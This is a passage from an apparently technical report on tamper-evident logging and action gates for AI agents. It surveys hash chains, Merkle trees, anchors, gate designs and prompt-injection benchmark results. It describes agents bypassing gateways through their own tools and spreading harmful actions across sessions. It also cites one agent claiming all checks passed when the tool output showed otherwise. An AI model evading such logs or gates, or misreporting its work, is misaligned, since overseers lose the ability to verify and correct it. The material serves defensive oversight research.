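Suppose somebody changes the €900 in entry 2 to €90 to make the refused request look less alarming. A verifier who redoes the calculation gets 380 × 7 + 90 = 2,750, so the digest should be 750. The stored digest is 560, so the verifier detects the change. If the forger replaces 560 with 750, the mismatch moves to entry 3, where the calculation now gives 750 × 7 + 120 = 5,370, for a digest of 370, but the log has 040.

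The toy function isn't collision resistant, so a forger could change €900 to €1,900 without changing any digest. Nobody knows how to find a change like that for SHA-256, and a real chain covers the whole entry, including the payee, the time and the decision. The recorder must also turn an entry into bytes in exactly one way, or an unaltered entry could fail the check. Agent Flight Recorder uses a fixed binary format for this reason. JSON, the usual text format for logs, allows the same content to be written in several ways.

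### Cutting off the end and rewriting the whole

If a forger deletes entry 4, the three remaining entries still have correct digests. The same is true wherever the log is cut off, as Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) point out in their paper on *BioFirewall*, a system that screens AI-generated plans for editing genomes. Without outside information, a verifier can't distinguish a truncated log from one that was always that short.

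After changing entry 2 and its digest, the forger can also recompute the digests that follow, replacing 040 with 370 and then 325 with 635 (370 × 7 + 45 = 2,635). Every line of the forged log now passes verification. A computer can do the same with SHA-256 very quickly, because computing a digest is easy and requires no secret. Ali and colleagues therefore claim only that their chain reveals accidental corruption and tampering by people without privileged access. To catch a privileged forger, someone must have noted the original digest, 325, beforehand, or the digests must depend on a secret that the forger doesn't have.

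### Signatures and keys that change

A digital signature uses such a secret. The gate signs each digest with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A person who can edit the log file but doesn't have the private key can no longer replace the digests. That person can still truncate the log, because the signature on entry 3 is valid whether or not entry 4 exists.

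*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks logs by how well they resist tampering. The right-hand column below follows from the attacks just described and isn't part of the paper's scale.

| Level | Protection | What a forger with full access to the log could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Change anything |
| 1 | Append-only storage, which doesn't allow deletion or reordering | Change anything, if they can get around the storage system's rules |
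| 2 | Hash chain | Cut off the end, or rewrite entries and recompute the digests |
| 3 | Signatures on entries or batches | Cut off the end, or rewrite entries if they also have the key |

Few agent systems reach the higher levels of this scale. Of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed, only two had tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. An operator can't fix this by signing an old log later, because somebody may have already altered it.

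Level 3 has a weakness too. The gate needs its private key in order to sign, so an intruder who takes over the gate's machine may get the key as well, and can then sign an entirely new history. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, addressed this with keys that change after every entry. (Schneier is not the Schneider who studied enforceable policies.) An earlier paper of theirs, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the procedure:

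1. The logging machine starts with a secret key *A*₀ and gives a copy to a trusted machine elsewhere.
2. For entry *j*, it adds the entry to the hash chain and computes a tag for the new digest, using key *A*ⱼ. Only somebody with that key can compute the right tag.
3. It computes the next key by hashing the current one, *A*ⱼ₊₁ = *H*(*A*ⱼ), and permanently erases *A*ⱼ.

An intruder who breaks in after entry 1,000 finds only *A*₁₀₀₁. They can compute later keys from it, but they can't reverse the hash to recover *A*₁₀₀₀ or any earlier key, so they can't make a valid tag for an altered old entry. The trusted machine still has *A*₀, so it can compute every key and check the whole log.

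To make truncation detectable, the machine ends the log with a closing entry and then erases the last key. If the intruder cuts the log back to entry 600, the log has no closing entry, and they can't add one without *A*₆₀₁. They also can't delete the log and pretend it never existed, because the trusted machine took part in starting it.

Schneier and Kelsey say that once an intruder controls the machine, no cryptography can stop it from logging whatever the intruder wants. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept the same limit for Agent Flight Recorder. Cryptography also can't prevent deletion, only reveal it. Prevention takes something physical, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout, and Schneier and Kelsey mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. They also say that their method is interesting only if the machine lacks a constant, reliable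 connection to a trusted one, since otherwise it could send each entry there immediately. Many AI agents run on well-connected machines, so their operators should probably start by sending log entries to a trusted machine.

If the firm also runs the "trusted" machine, it knows *A*₀ and can forge any entry. Changing keys still protect the firm from an intruder, but they don't protect an outside reviewer against forgery by the firm.

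### Merkle trees

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) assume that whoever keeps the log may be dishonest from the start. This suits a safety case, where the party keeping the log is usually the one arguing that its system is safe. Under their scheme, the log keeper has to prove its honesty to auditors repeatedly, so the proofs have to be efficient.

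To prove that one entry belongs to a hash chain, the log keeper has to supply everything needed to recompute the chain from that entry to the end. Crosby and Wallach put the size of this proof at up to 800 MB for a log of 80 million events, compared with 3 KB for their own prototype.

The saving comes from arranging the digests in a Merkle tree. With four entries, whose digests are *h*₁ to *h*₄, the tree is:

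*a* = *H*(*h*₁ || *h*₂)  
*b* = *H*(*h*₃ || *h*₄)  
*R*₄ = *H*(*a* || *b*)

*R*₄ is the root, and it depends on every entry. Suppose an auditor already has the root and wants to check that entry 2 is in the log. The log keeper sends entry 2 with an inclusion proof, which consists of *h*₁ and *b*. The auditor hashes entry 2 to get *h*₂, combines it with *h*₁ to get *a*, combines *a* with *b*, and checks that the result is *R*₄. The proof contains two hashes for a log of four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A million entries is slightly fewer than 2²⁰, so the proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

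The auditor also needs to know that the log keeper has only added entries and hasn't changed old ones. Suppose the log has grown to eight entries, with root *R*₈ = *H*(*R*₄ || *c*), where *c* covers entries 5 to 8. In a consistency proof, the log keeper sends *c*, and the auditor combines it with the *R*₄ they kept from last time and checks that the result is *R*₈. If the log keeper had altered any of the first four entries, nobody could feasibly find a *c* that passes. Other log lengths take a few more hashes, but the number grows only with the logarithm of the length.

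The proofs reveal tampering only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach stress that a log keeper who knows nobody will check an entry can change it without being caught. They assume at least one incorruptible auditor and require the programs that submit events to pass each new root to auditors immediately. A safety case that offers a tamper-evident log as evidence should therefore state who checks it and how often.

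Agent Flight Recorder groups log entries into epochs, usually of 100 entries in the tests, and builds a Merkle tree for each epoch. It then chains the epochs by hashing each tree's root with the previous epoch root: *R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ || *R*ₜ₋₁), where *M*ₜ is the root of the tree for epoch *t* and *R*ₜ is the epoch root. A missing epoch therefore leaves a visible gap in the chain.

### Anchors

An anchor is a digest of the log's state, held by someone the log keeper doesn't control. In the invoice example, the firm could email the number 325 to its insurer at the end of the morning. The rewritten log ends in 635 and the truncated log in 040, so the insurer would notice either change.

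*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), which describes a gate for robots controlled by language models, proves that this works in general. Suppose a forger changes an entry in an anchored log. From that entry on, the original and forged chains hash different data. If both chains still end in the anchored digest, their digests must match again at some point, and at the first such point two different inputs have the same digest. This is a collision, which is infeasible to find for a good hash function. If the forger instead cuts off the end of the log, the last digest no longer matches the anchor.

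The proof covers only entries that precede an anchor. If an agent logs 50 actions a minute and anchors are 10 minutes apart, then just before the next anchor the log keeper can rewrite any of the 500 entries made since the last one undetected. Anchoring every minute would reduce this to 50. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest that a high-risk deployment might anchor after every privileged action.

The cost depends on who holds the anchors. Agent Flight Recorder puts them on a public blockchain, a ledger of which many independent parties keep copies. Each anchor contains only an epoch root and a pointer to the previous anchor, so it reveals nothing about what the agent did. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work for 100 anchors on a test network and projected the fees. One anchor would cost about $6.89 on the main Ethereum blockchain and about 0.23 cents on a cheaper network built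 on top of it. An anchor every 10 minutes would cost about $990 a day on the main blockchain and 33 cents on the cheaper network.

Many safety cases won't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues think one is justified when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed in advance on a neutral party to hold the anchors. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and where the parties have agreed on an auditor, a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler. A developer and its regulator can usually agree on an auditor before deployment.

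Wherever the anchors are, somebody has to check that they arrive on time. If the network is down, or the operator deliberately delays them, the agent keeps acting and unprotected entries accumulate. An anchor also doesn't preserve the log's contents. If the operator loses the entries and nobody has a copy, the anchor proves only that a log existed.

### Different logs for different readers

A dishonest firm could send its insurer the original invoice log with the number 325, and its regulator the forged log with the number 635. Each reader would find that the log matches its anchor. This is called equivocation, and neither reader can detect it alone.

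Auditors can detect conflicting histories by comparing anchors. In Crosby and Wallach's design, auditors exchange the roots they receive, or the log keeper publishes each root where everyone sees the same one. If two auditors hold roots from different times, they can ask the log keeper for a consistency proof between them, which it can't produce if the roots come from conflicting histories.

Certificate Transparency applies these ideas to the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. According to a mailing-list post by Nordberg (2014), *Auditable logs?*, it uses Merkle trees of the kind Crosby and Wallach describe. Comparison matters there because a dishonest log could show a fraudulent certificate to a visitor's browser and hide it from the website's owner.

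A public blockchain makes the comparison simpler because all readers consult the same list of anchors. If a recorder submits two anchors for the same epoch, Agent Flight Recorder treats the earlier one as valid and the later one as evidence of misbehaviour. But readers must first know which recorder is official, since an operator could otherwise run two recorders and anchor a different history with each. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it to a separate announcement, such as a signed statement from the operator, to identify the official recorder.

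The four levels of Nian and colleagues don't cover anchoring or comparison. Two logs can both be at level 3 even though one has several independent observers and the other depends entirely on a key its operator holds. A reviewer should therefore still ask about a level 3 log's anchors.

### Overhead and test results

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the overhead of each layer by recording 10,000 synthetic agent actions in each of 30 runs on one Apple computer.

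| Configuration | Median time per entry | 99th percentile | Storage per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 30.7 µs | 272 bytes |
| Structured entries | 6.0 µs | 10.0 µs | 476 bytes |
| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | 76.8 µs | 477 bytes |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 bytes |
| With anchors | 47.6 µs | 30.0 ms | 512 bytes |

The full system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per entry compared with a plain log. "Agent Flight Recorder" describes it as adding about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but those figures are totals. The slow cases in the lower rows occur at the end of each epoch, when the recorder builds the tree and signs the anchor. A real deployment could do some of that work in the background. At 50 actions a minute, the full log would grow by about 37 MB a day. On 38 actions from real runs of a coding agent, the full system added about 14 microseconds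 per entry.

The log adds little overhead compared with the gate itself. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a gate that checks each tool call and writes signed, hash-chained records. Over 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 23.1 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. That includes extracting the contents of the call, sending them to the gate, classifying them and applying the policy. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so the delay hardly matters. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Aegis comes from the same research group, and nobody outside it has replicated these results. Even so, an operator would find it hard to argue that a tamper-evident log is too slow.

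Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions, including the last two. With the hash chain alone, the verifier detected 90% of edits, 90% of deletions and every reordering. It missed the edit and the deletion of the final entry because each entry in Agent Flight Recorder stores the digest of the one before it, so nothing in the chain covers the last. With Merkle trees, the verifier detected all the edits, deletions and reorderings. It detected forked histories, which a log keeper needs in order to equivocate, only once anchors were in place, and then it detected all ten. There were no false alarms.

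These percentages come from tests that simulated a careless forger. The chain alone could catch an edit in the middle of the log only because the test left the later digests unchanged, and a forger with enough access would recompute them. The test also favored the trees at the end of the log, because 10,000 is a multiple of 100 and the final entry therefore belonged to a finished epoch. In a running log, the newest entries usually belong to an epoch that is still open, and no tree covers them yet. The tests are evidence that the software does what its design requires, but confidence that a skilled forger can't alter old entries has to come from the anchors and from arguments like Chepuri and Srivastava's proof.

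Structured entries also make a log easier to search. In one simulated incident, a text search of the plain log for policy checks returned 79 matches, one of which was relevant, while a search of the structured log returned only that one. The experimenters wrote the incidents and the queries themselves, so investigators of a real incident might see a smaller benefit.

### Erasing data without breaking the chain

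An audit log may contain customers' names, bank details or medical information, and the law may require the operator to delete them. If the chain covers those details directly, deleting them breaks it.

The solution is to include only a digest of the sensitive content in the chain. In *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), a gateway that authorises agents' tool calls, each row of the audit log contains the encrypted content, a digest of that content and the gateway's decision. The row's hash covers the digest and the decision but not the encrypted content. When the retention period ends, the gateway clears the encrypted content, keeps the row and adds a new row to record the erasure. A verifier can still check the whole chain and see that the gateway allowed or refused something at that point, but can't recover the details.

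Agent Flight Recorder makes the same separation and gives every entry its own encryption key, so an operator can let an auditor read three entries out of a thousand without revealing the rest. The recorder derives these keys from an epoch key, which it derives from a master secret. Destroying one entry's key doesn't help if the operator can derive it again, so Bindschaedler and colleagues say the operator has to destroy or replace the epoch key. By the same logic, a surviving master secret could regenerate the old epoch key. They don't claim that their method satisfies data protection law.

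A digest can also reveal content that is easy to guess. If the erased content were only a known supplier and an amount up to €500, someone could hash all 50,000 possible amounts and see which one matches the digest. Mixing a random value into the content before hashing prevents this, as long as that value is erased along with the content.

### Actions that never reach the recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a non-goal. Their recorder "guarantees integrity of recorded events, not that all events reach the recorder". The chained epoch roots reveal a missing epoch, but not an action the recorder omitted when writing an epoch.

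So signatures, changing keys and frequent anchors would not have revealed the €250 payment that bypassed the gate. The checks would also succeed if the gate had written a false entry.

Kodathala tested a gateway with two agent runtimes, the programs that run the model and its tools. When a runtime's own tools for running commands, handling files and using the web were left on, the model used them for the sensitive action and bypassed the gateway.

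As future work, Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. A verifier could then confirm that nobody had switched off the recording or modified the gateway, which would be good evidence for the protection and continuity claims. This check wouldn't show that the agent has no way to act outside the gateway. Kodathala's strongest measure against that is to keep all passwords and access keys on the gateway, so that a tool that bypasses it has no credentials.

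## A gate that records each action before it runs: Bounded Agents

Agent Flight Recorder can't reveal an action that never reached it. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) tries to rule out such gaps for every action that passes through a gate, which must commit a record to an append-only store before the action may execute. The design also has rules about combinations of actions, because an agent can do harm through steps that are each permitted.

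### One request from start to finish

Suppose the firm puts this gate in front of its invoice assistant. When an employee asks the assistant to pay the morning's invoices, the firm's infrastructure opens a session and signs a statement of what the assistant may do, what the task is and how much it may do in total. The assistant can't change this statement. A payment then goes through five steps:

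1. Request: the assistant asks to pay Harlow Paper €380, and the gate holds the request.
2. Policy check: the gate refuses unless six conditions hold. The requester has a verified identity. The action is in scope, completes no forbidden combination and fits the session's budgets. It belongs to this task and this policy version. A human has approved it, if its impact is high. The evidence store is reachable. The action fits the declared task.
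3. Committed record: the gate writes an entry with the action, the requester, the scope, the policy version, the parameters, the decision and the hash that links it to the previous entry.
4. Execution: the gate forwards the payment to the bank.
5. Outcome: the bank's reply goes back to the assistant. Muruaga's list of what an entry contains doesn't include the outcome.

Muruaga leaves the validation of individual parameters to other software, so the €500 limit would need a separate check.

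### Why every released action has a record

For every action it releases, the gate ensures that the store confirms the record before the action starts. Muruaga concludes from this ordering that "no executed action lacks evidence".

Recording each action before it runs is better than logging it afterwards, when a crash between the payment and the log entry can leave the payment unrecorded. But this reasoning applies only to actions the gate releases, so it doesn't cover the €250 payment at 09:06. Muruaga assumes the mediation claim.

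*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) similarly proves that every change inside a declared boundary has an earlier record if three conditions hold. Only one component may hold credentials that can change anything inside the boundary. That component must wait for a signed confirmation from the recorder before each change, and nobody may have compromised the recorder's signing key. The proof no longer applies if a password that allows such changes leaks.

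Rhodes and Kang also bound the probability that an attacker can get a record accepted even though the system broke one of its guarantees. If the cryptography is sound, the bound is a negligible amount plus three terms for deployment failures. One of these terms, ε_tc, is the probability that a change has no record. Better control of credentials reduces it, but better signatures don't.

The confirmation also has to mean that the record will survive. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes tests of software that logs each call with side effects before the tool starts. In those tests, an entry counts as "written" once the software has handed it to the operating system, which may not yet have saved it to disk. A power cut could then erase the entry for a payment the bank has already made, even though the software logged the payment first.

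### Crashes and unknown outcomes

A record made before execution shows what the gate allowed but not what happened next, which matters when there is a crash. The table shows the €380 payment under three ways of keeping the log, with a crash at each of four moments.

| Moment of the crash | Payment made? | Log with intent entries only | Log with outcome entries only | Log with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
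| Before the intent entry | No | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| After the intent entry, before the request leaves | No | "Allowed" | Nothing | Intent, no outcome |
| After the bank pays, before the outcome entry | Yes | "Allowed" | Nothing | Intent, no outcome |
| After the outcome entry | Yes | "Allowed" | "Paid" | Intent and outcome |

If the log has only intent entries, a payment that never left looks the same as one that succeeded, and if it has only outcome entries, the bank can make a payment that the log doesn't show. When the log has both, an intent entry without an outcome marks the payment as unresolved, but the firm still doesn't know whether Harlow Paper has its money. If the assistant tries again, it may pay twice.

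*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime for agents that keeps both entries and has a rule for each kind of crash. If there is no intent entry, the runtime never sent the request. If there is one but the runtime can establish that it hadn't started sending the request, it abandons the attempt. Otherwise it marks the outcome as unknown and doesn't repeat the action, since neither a timeout nor a dead process is evidence that nothing happened. Zhang tested this by crashing the software at six points while a separate ledger recorded what the outside service received. In all six tests, the runtime sent each request at most once.

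*Nexus* (2026) reports an experiment on the hardest case in the table. Testers replaced the agent's process just after an outside service had committed an effect and before the agent could report it. With a guarded journal, the run paused at the unknown result, and no further effect occurred until the caller explicitly asked for a retry and accepted the risk of a duplicate.

*KedgeFlow* (2026), which describes a control system for business agents, adds that "no dispatch" and "no effect" are different findings. It also recommends allowing for late effects before granting new permission. This caution is needed because a payment whose outcome is unknown may still complete minutes later. In the tests in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a command kept running after the user pressed Stop and after a timeout.

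To settle an unknown outcome, someone has to check the system where the effect would have occurred. Many tools make this difficult. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined 98,291 tools available through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used interface for agents. Many of the tools carry standard labels about their behaviour, but these are only rough hints. They can't fully express any of the properties needed to rule out the failures the paper catalogues, such as a way to learn whether an effect occurred. The invoice assistant is an easier case because the firm can check the bank's list.

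Even an outcome entry needs careful wording. *Work Agents* (2026) distinguishes between an attempted action, a call the interface has accepted, an effect present in the target system, and an effect someone has checked against the requirement. If the bank replies "request received", the gate should log only an accepted call, because the bank may still reject the payment.

A restarted system also shouldn't treat an old intent entry as permission, because the firm may have removed Harlow Paper from the supplier list in the meantime. Agent libOS checks permissions again immediately before it sends a request, and its records never count as authority to act. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) instead gives each piece of evidence for an action an expiry time. This limits how stale the evidence can be, although the facts can still change before it expires.

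### When the log is unavailable

If Muruaga's gate can't reach the evidence store, it blocks every action. This keeps the completeness claim true for the actions it releases, but the assistant can't pay invoices until somebody repairs the store, and anyone who can take the store offline can stop the assistant. The store also can't record what the assistant tried to do during the outage, which may be the period reviewers most want to know about.

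This is probably acceptable for late invoices, but it may not be for an agent that controls a cooling system, or one that has completed half of a transfer and can't finish or reverse it. A safety case for such an agent has to argue that stopping is safe, or provide another way to reach a safe state.

Refusal also can't help with an action that has already started. If the store fails after the payment but before the outcome entry is written, the money has been sent and the log contains only the intent.

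Normal operation should be fast. In Muruaga's tests, the policy check took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of trials on an idle laptop, but this headline figure excludes writing to the evidence store. In Rhodes and Kang's prototype, sealing the record took 0.8 milliseconds, and the whole system added about 2.7 milliseconds per execution on a single machine.

### Permitted actions that add up to harm

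An agent that may read confidential files and send email outside the firm can leak the files without exceeding either permission. Muruaga's composition rule addresses this with a list of forbidden pairs of action types. The gate tracks which types the agent has already used in the session and refuses any action whose type forms a forbidden pair with one of them. If "read confidential" and "send outside" are a forbidden pair, whichever comes first blocks the other for the rest of the session.

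Muruaga proves that this works if every forbidden outcome requires both actions from at least one pair in *X*. A sequence of allowed actions that produced a forbidden outcome would have to include both actions from some pair. But when the agent requested the later one, the earlier one would already be in *H*, so the gate would refuse the request. The proof also assumes that *X* stays fixed during the session and that the gate considers one request at a time, since two sub-agents could otherwise each take one action from a pair simultaneously.

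For the invoice assistant, the firm could forbid the pair "edit supplier list" and "pay supplier". That would stop the assistant from adding an unapproved payee and then paying it in the same session. It wouldn't stop the forty payments of €500, because they are all the same type of action. The session's budget for irreversible effects could stop them. In one of Muruaga's tests, the budget allowed two transfers and the gate refused the third.

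Some harmful sequences don't contain a forbidden pair. For example, an agent might read a file, copy its contents into a shared document, and send the document to a colleague. Muruaga adds ordered lists of three or more action types to catch such cases. But the gate starts each session with an empty memory, and Muruaga reports from a test that an agent can still read in one session and send in the next. The declared task can also switch off a pair. If an employee asks the assistant to read confidential contracts and email them to a lawyer, the pair has to be off for that session, and the rule no longer protects the contracts.

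For the scope claim, the theorem lets reviewers judge whether the firm has listed every unacceptable outcome and found a pair or sequence that each one needs, instead of judging every possible sequence of permitted actions. That is more manageable, but it still depends on someone thinking of every unacceptable outcome and what it requires. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges the same gap in a design that demands independent evidence for each high-risk action, since an agent can divide a harmful goal into individually legitimate steps.

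### What got through in the tests

Muruaga used three public benchmarks of attacks on agents. Most of the attacks are prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in text the agent will read.

The AgentDojo benchmark simulates workspaces, banks, travel services and Slack accounts. Muruaga paired its user tasks with attacks and ran each of the 609 pairs with and without the gate, using Claude Haiku 4.5. The test software inserted the attacker's tool call itself, just after the model's first legitimate call. This suits a containment argument because the result doesn't depend on whether an attacker could have fooled the model.

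The tests on InjecAgent (1,054 cases) and Agent Security Bench, or ASB (400 cases), checked whether the gate's rules would block the attacker's tool, given the actions that came before it. They didn't run a model. Without the gate, every attack counted as a success.

| Test | Cases | Attacks that succeeded despite the gate |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all attacks | 609 | 18 (3.0%) |
| InjecAgent, data theft | 544 | 0 |
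| InjecAgent, direct harm | 510 | 308 (60.4%) |
| ASB, disruptive attacks | 200 | 0 |
| ASB, stealthy attacks | 200 | 60 (30.0%) |

The gate was very good at stopping data theft, which usually takes two actions. In AgentDojo, such attacks succeeded in 75–100% of cases without the gate, depending on the domain, and never with it. The gate was much weaker against harm that takes one action. The 308 direct-harm attacks in InjecAgent each used a single action within the agent's scope, so there was no combination of actions to forbid. The 60 stealthy attacks in ASB used two data-export tools that the test had labelled as "write" instead of "send outside". Muruaga says the existing rules would have blocked these attacks if the tools had been labelled correctly.

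Of the 18 attacks that succeeded in AgentDojo, 14 created calendar events or changed scheduled payments when the user's own task involved the same type of action. The other four deleted files, which the gate allowed because its list of forbidden pairs didn't include reading and deleting. Muruaga doesn't regard either problem as a core limitation. That is fair for a claim that the gate enforces its rules, but both problems count against a scope claim.

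The workspace rules allowed the four deletions despite having a coverage score of 1.0, the maximum. Muruaga's coverage score is the share of listed outcomes that the rules address, so it can't account for an outcome, or a route to it, that nobody listed. When Muruaga removed just one pair from the InjecAgent rules, the success rate of data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%.

The rules also interfered with legitimate work. In a separate test on 949 AgentDojo pairs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of user tasks the agent completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gate refused everything that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated human gave approval.

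Muruaga also wrote 24 attacks with full knowledge of the design, and the gate blocked all but the one that used two sessions. No outside red team has tested the gate, and the benchmark attacks don't adapt after a refusal.

### A gate on another machine: aiAuthZ

Muruaga assumes that an attacker can't compromise the gate or the evidence store. Placing them on a separate machine gives a reviewer some reason to accept that assumption. In Kodathala's aiAuthZ, the gate, the policy and the keys are on a host that the agent has no credentials for, so a hijacked agent can't rewrite its own rules. This supports the protection claim, as long as nobody compromises that host.

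Separating the gate from the agent doesn't guarantee that the gate controls the agent's actions. By default, aiAuthZ only returns a verdict, and the agent's own software then executes the action or doesn't. The log therefore shows whether aiAuthZ allowed or refused an action, but not whether the action happened. Besides keeping credentials on the gate, Kodathala offers two weaker measures against bypass: a program that checks the agent's configuration for overlapping tools, and a network whose only exit is the gate.

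Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios. Among the 14 models with complete results, the share of scenarios in which the model never attempted the dangerous action ranged from 38% to 100%. The gate blocked every dangerous call the models made. Kodathala says it is no surprise that a policy which forbids a tool blocks it, but the consistency across models is useful because a containment argument depends on it.

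The gate also checks who is requesting the action. On nine reconstructed incidents, the full design blocked every attack, while a version that checked only the action and its arguments blocked four. The other five attacks involved someone posing as the owner and using a tool the owner was allowed to use. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the gate blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee.

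An outside reviewer has to trust whoever holds the secrets, as with Schneier and Kelsey's changing keys. The gate has a copy of each user's signing key, so the operator could forge a user's request.

### Agent libOS: 0 of 119

Zhang reports that Agent libOS allowed no unauthorised effects among 119, wrongly refused none of 119 permitted ones, and achieved 100% "audit completeness". These figures come from 33 prepared tasks in which a script, not a language model, chose the actions.

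The tasks did include opportunities for violations, since a simple wrapper around the same tools let through 20 unauthorised effects out of 29. When Zhang removed the isolation between processes, 2 of 121 effects were unauthorised, so the test can detect the loss of that safeguard. But when Zhang removed the approval check on individual operations, none of the 118 effects were unauthorised, although one of the 33 tasks failed. The test can therefore show zero violations even when a safeguard is missing.

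Bounded Agents defines audit completeness narrowly. For each task, Zhang divides the number of effects that have a matching audit record by the number that definitely occurred, then averages over the tasks. A task with no effects scores 100%. An effect with an unknown outcome invalidates that task's result, so readers can learn little from the score about the crashes that make real logs incomplete. An effect that the test software didn't observe would be missing from both numbers. A matching record also isn't necessarily protected, since an administrator with database access can alter it.

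The figures are good evidence that the software does what Zhang intended in these 33 situations, and a developer could rerun the tasks after each change to catch new faults. The figures don't estimate how often an agent in ordinary use would cause an unauthorised effect or leave one unrecorded, because the tasks weren't a random sample of real work. Zhang warns against reading them as a measure of risk in the open world.

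### Which policy and which gate

To support the continuity claim, log entries can identify the policy and the gate behind each decision. Muruaga's entries include the policy version. Rhodes and Kang tie each event to a hash of the policy. A hash is more reliable than a label such as "version 12" because somebody could change the policy and keep the label. An entry can also identify the gate's build by a hash of its program.

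Suppose the firm raises the assistant's limit to €5,000 on Tuesday and lowers it again on Wednesday. The current policy would not show the change. With a policy hash in every entry, a reviewer can compare each hash with the one from the assessment and find every payment the gate approved under the higher limit.

But the gate writes these entries itself, and a modified gate could copy the old hash into them. Hardware attestation, which Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest for their recorder, makes that harder. Some processors can hash the program loaded into a protected area and sign the result with a key that the program can't read. Salfeld-Nebgen proposes this for cases where an agent has to calculate something as part of a request, such as a drug dose. The agent runs approved code and submits an attestation, and a separate hub accepts the answer only if the code's hash matches a registered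 one.

A reviewer could check the gate in the same way. If the gate creates its log-signing key inside the protected area and the attestation covers the matching public key, a valid signature connects each entry to the attested program. The attestation or the entry must also include a hash of the policy, because the same program can load a different policy. As Rhodes and Kang point out, an attested program can still carry out an unauthorised sequence of actions. Attestation can establish that the gate is the one the reviewers assessed, but if they missed a forbidden pair, the gate will miss it too.

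## Checking an agent's record against a second record: the Hearsay study

The €250 payment that bypassed the invoice assistant's gate was discovered only because the bank kept its own list of payments. Many agents work where no outside party keeps such a list. A coding agent edits files and runs programs on one machine, and often the only record of what it did is the one its harness wrote. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked whether someone who wasn't present can check such a record without trusting the software that produced it. They kept a second record outside the harness and measured how well comparing the two reveals omitted or invented actions.

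In March 2026, *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* had already proposed checking an agent's account of its own steps against separately captured tool calls and file changes. Dai and colleagues mostly add measurement.

### The runs, and who wrote what

The study uses five open-source coding harnesses: aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent. In each of fourteen tasks, the agent has to fix a fault in a program. Eight tasks use small invented projects to recreate failures from real production systems, such as a "dry run" option that writes data when it should change nothing. The other six are real bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection drawn from open-source Python projects. Each harness attempted each task twice, for at most seven minutes.

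| Set of runs | Model driving the agent | Harnesses | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Claude Sonnet 5 | all five | 140 |
| Second-driver | DeepSeek V4 Pro | all five | 140 |
| Third-vendor | GPT-5.5 | aider, SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent | 84 |

The language models Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro then acted as examiners. Each read the records of the primary runs, named the fault the agent had worked on, and quoted passages in support. A program searched the material for each quotation and labelled those it found by their author. It found 96% of Claude's quotations, 93% of Gemini's and 85% of DeepSeek's, and counted the rest as unsupported. The agent's own words count as narration. Tool output that the harness saved counts as corroborated, and text that the harness didn't write at all counts as both corroborated and witnessed. In one record, for example, a tool's output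 showed that a test file was unchanged, and the agent's next message said that all checks had passed. A quotation from the output counts as corroborated, and one from the message counts as narration.

The label depends only on where the passage appears, so an examiner can't improve it by describing weak evidence as strong. Five human annotators agreed with the program on 82 of 100 sampled passages. In 10 of the other 18, the annotators had missed a passage that the program found word for word.

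The records greatly helped the examiners diagnose faults. With the final code alone, they named the fault in 17% (Claude), 14% (Gemini) and 3% (DeepSeek) of the primary runs. With the harness's record and two files that the experimenters added, they named it in 91%, 74% and 81%. But only 16–22% of the passages they quoted were witnessed, and all of those came from the two added files, which held the failing test's output before the run and the final changes to the code. An ordinary user of these harnesses would not have had either file from an independent source.

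The examiners also overstated how much of their evidence was corroborated. Gemini described 96% of its quotations as corroborated, but the program classed only 41% that way. Claude's gap was the smallest, at 87% against the program's 69%. Anyone who bases a safety case on a model's summary of a log should therefore check where the quoted passages come from.

### Sixteen frameworks without an independent record

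Dai and colleagues also searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including the five harnesses, for a log that an outsider could check against something the framework didn't write, and found none. Three frameworks earned partial credit for keeping an append-only audit log, and the other thirteen had no such log. Fourteen of the sixteen either kept no durable main record of a session or rewrote or deleted that record in normal operation.

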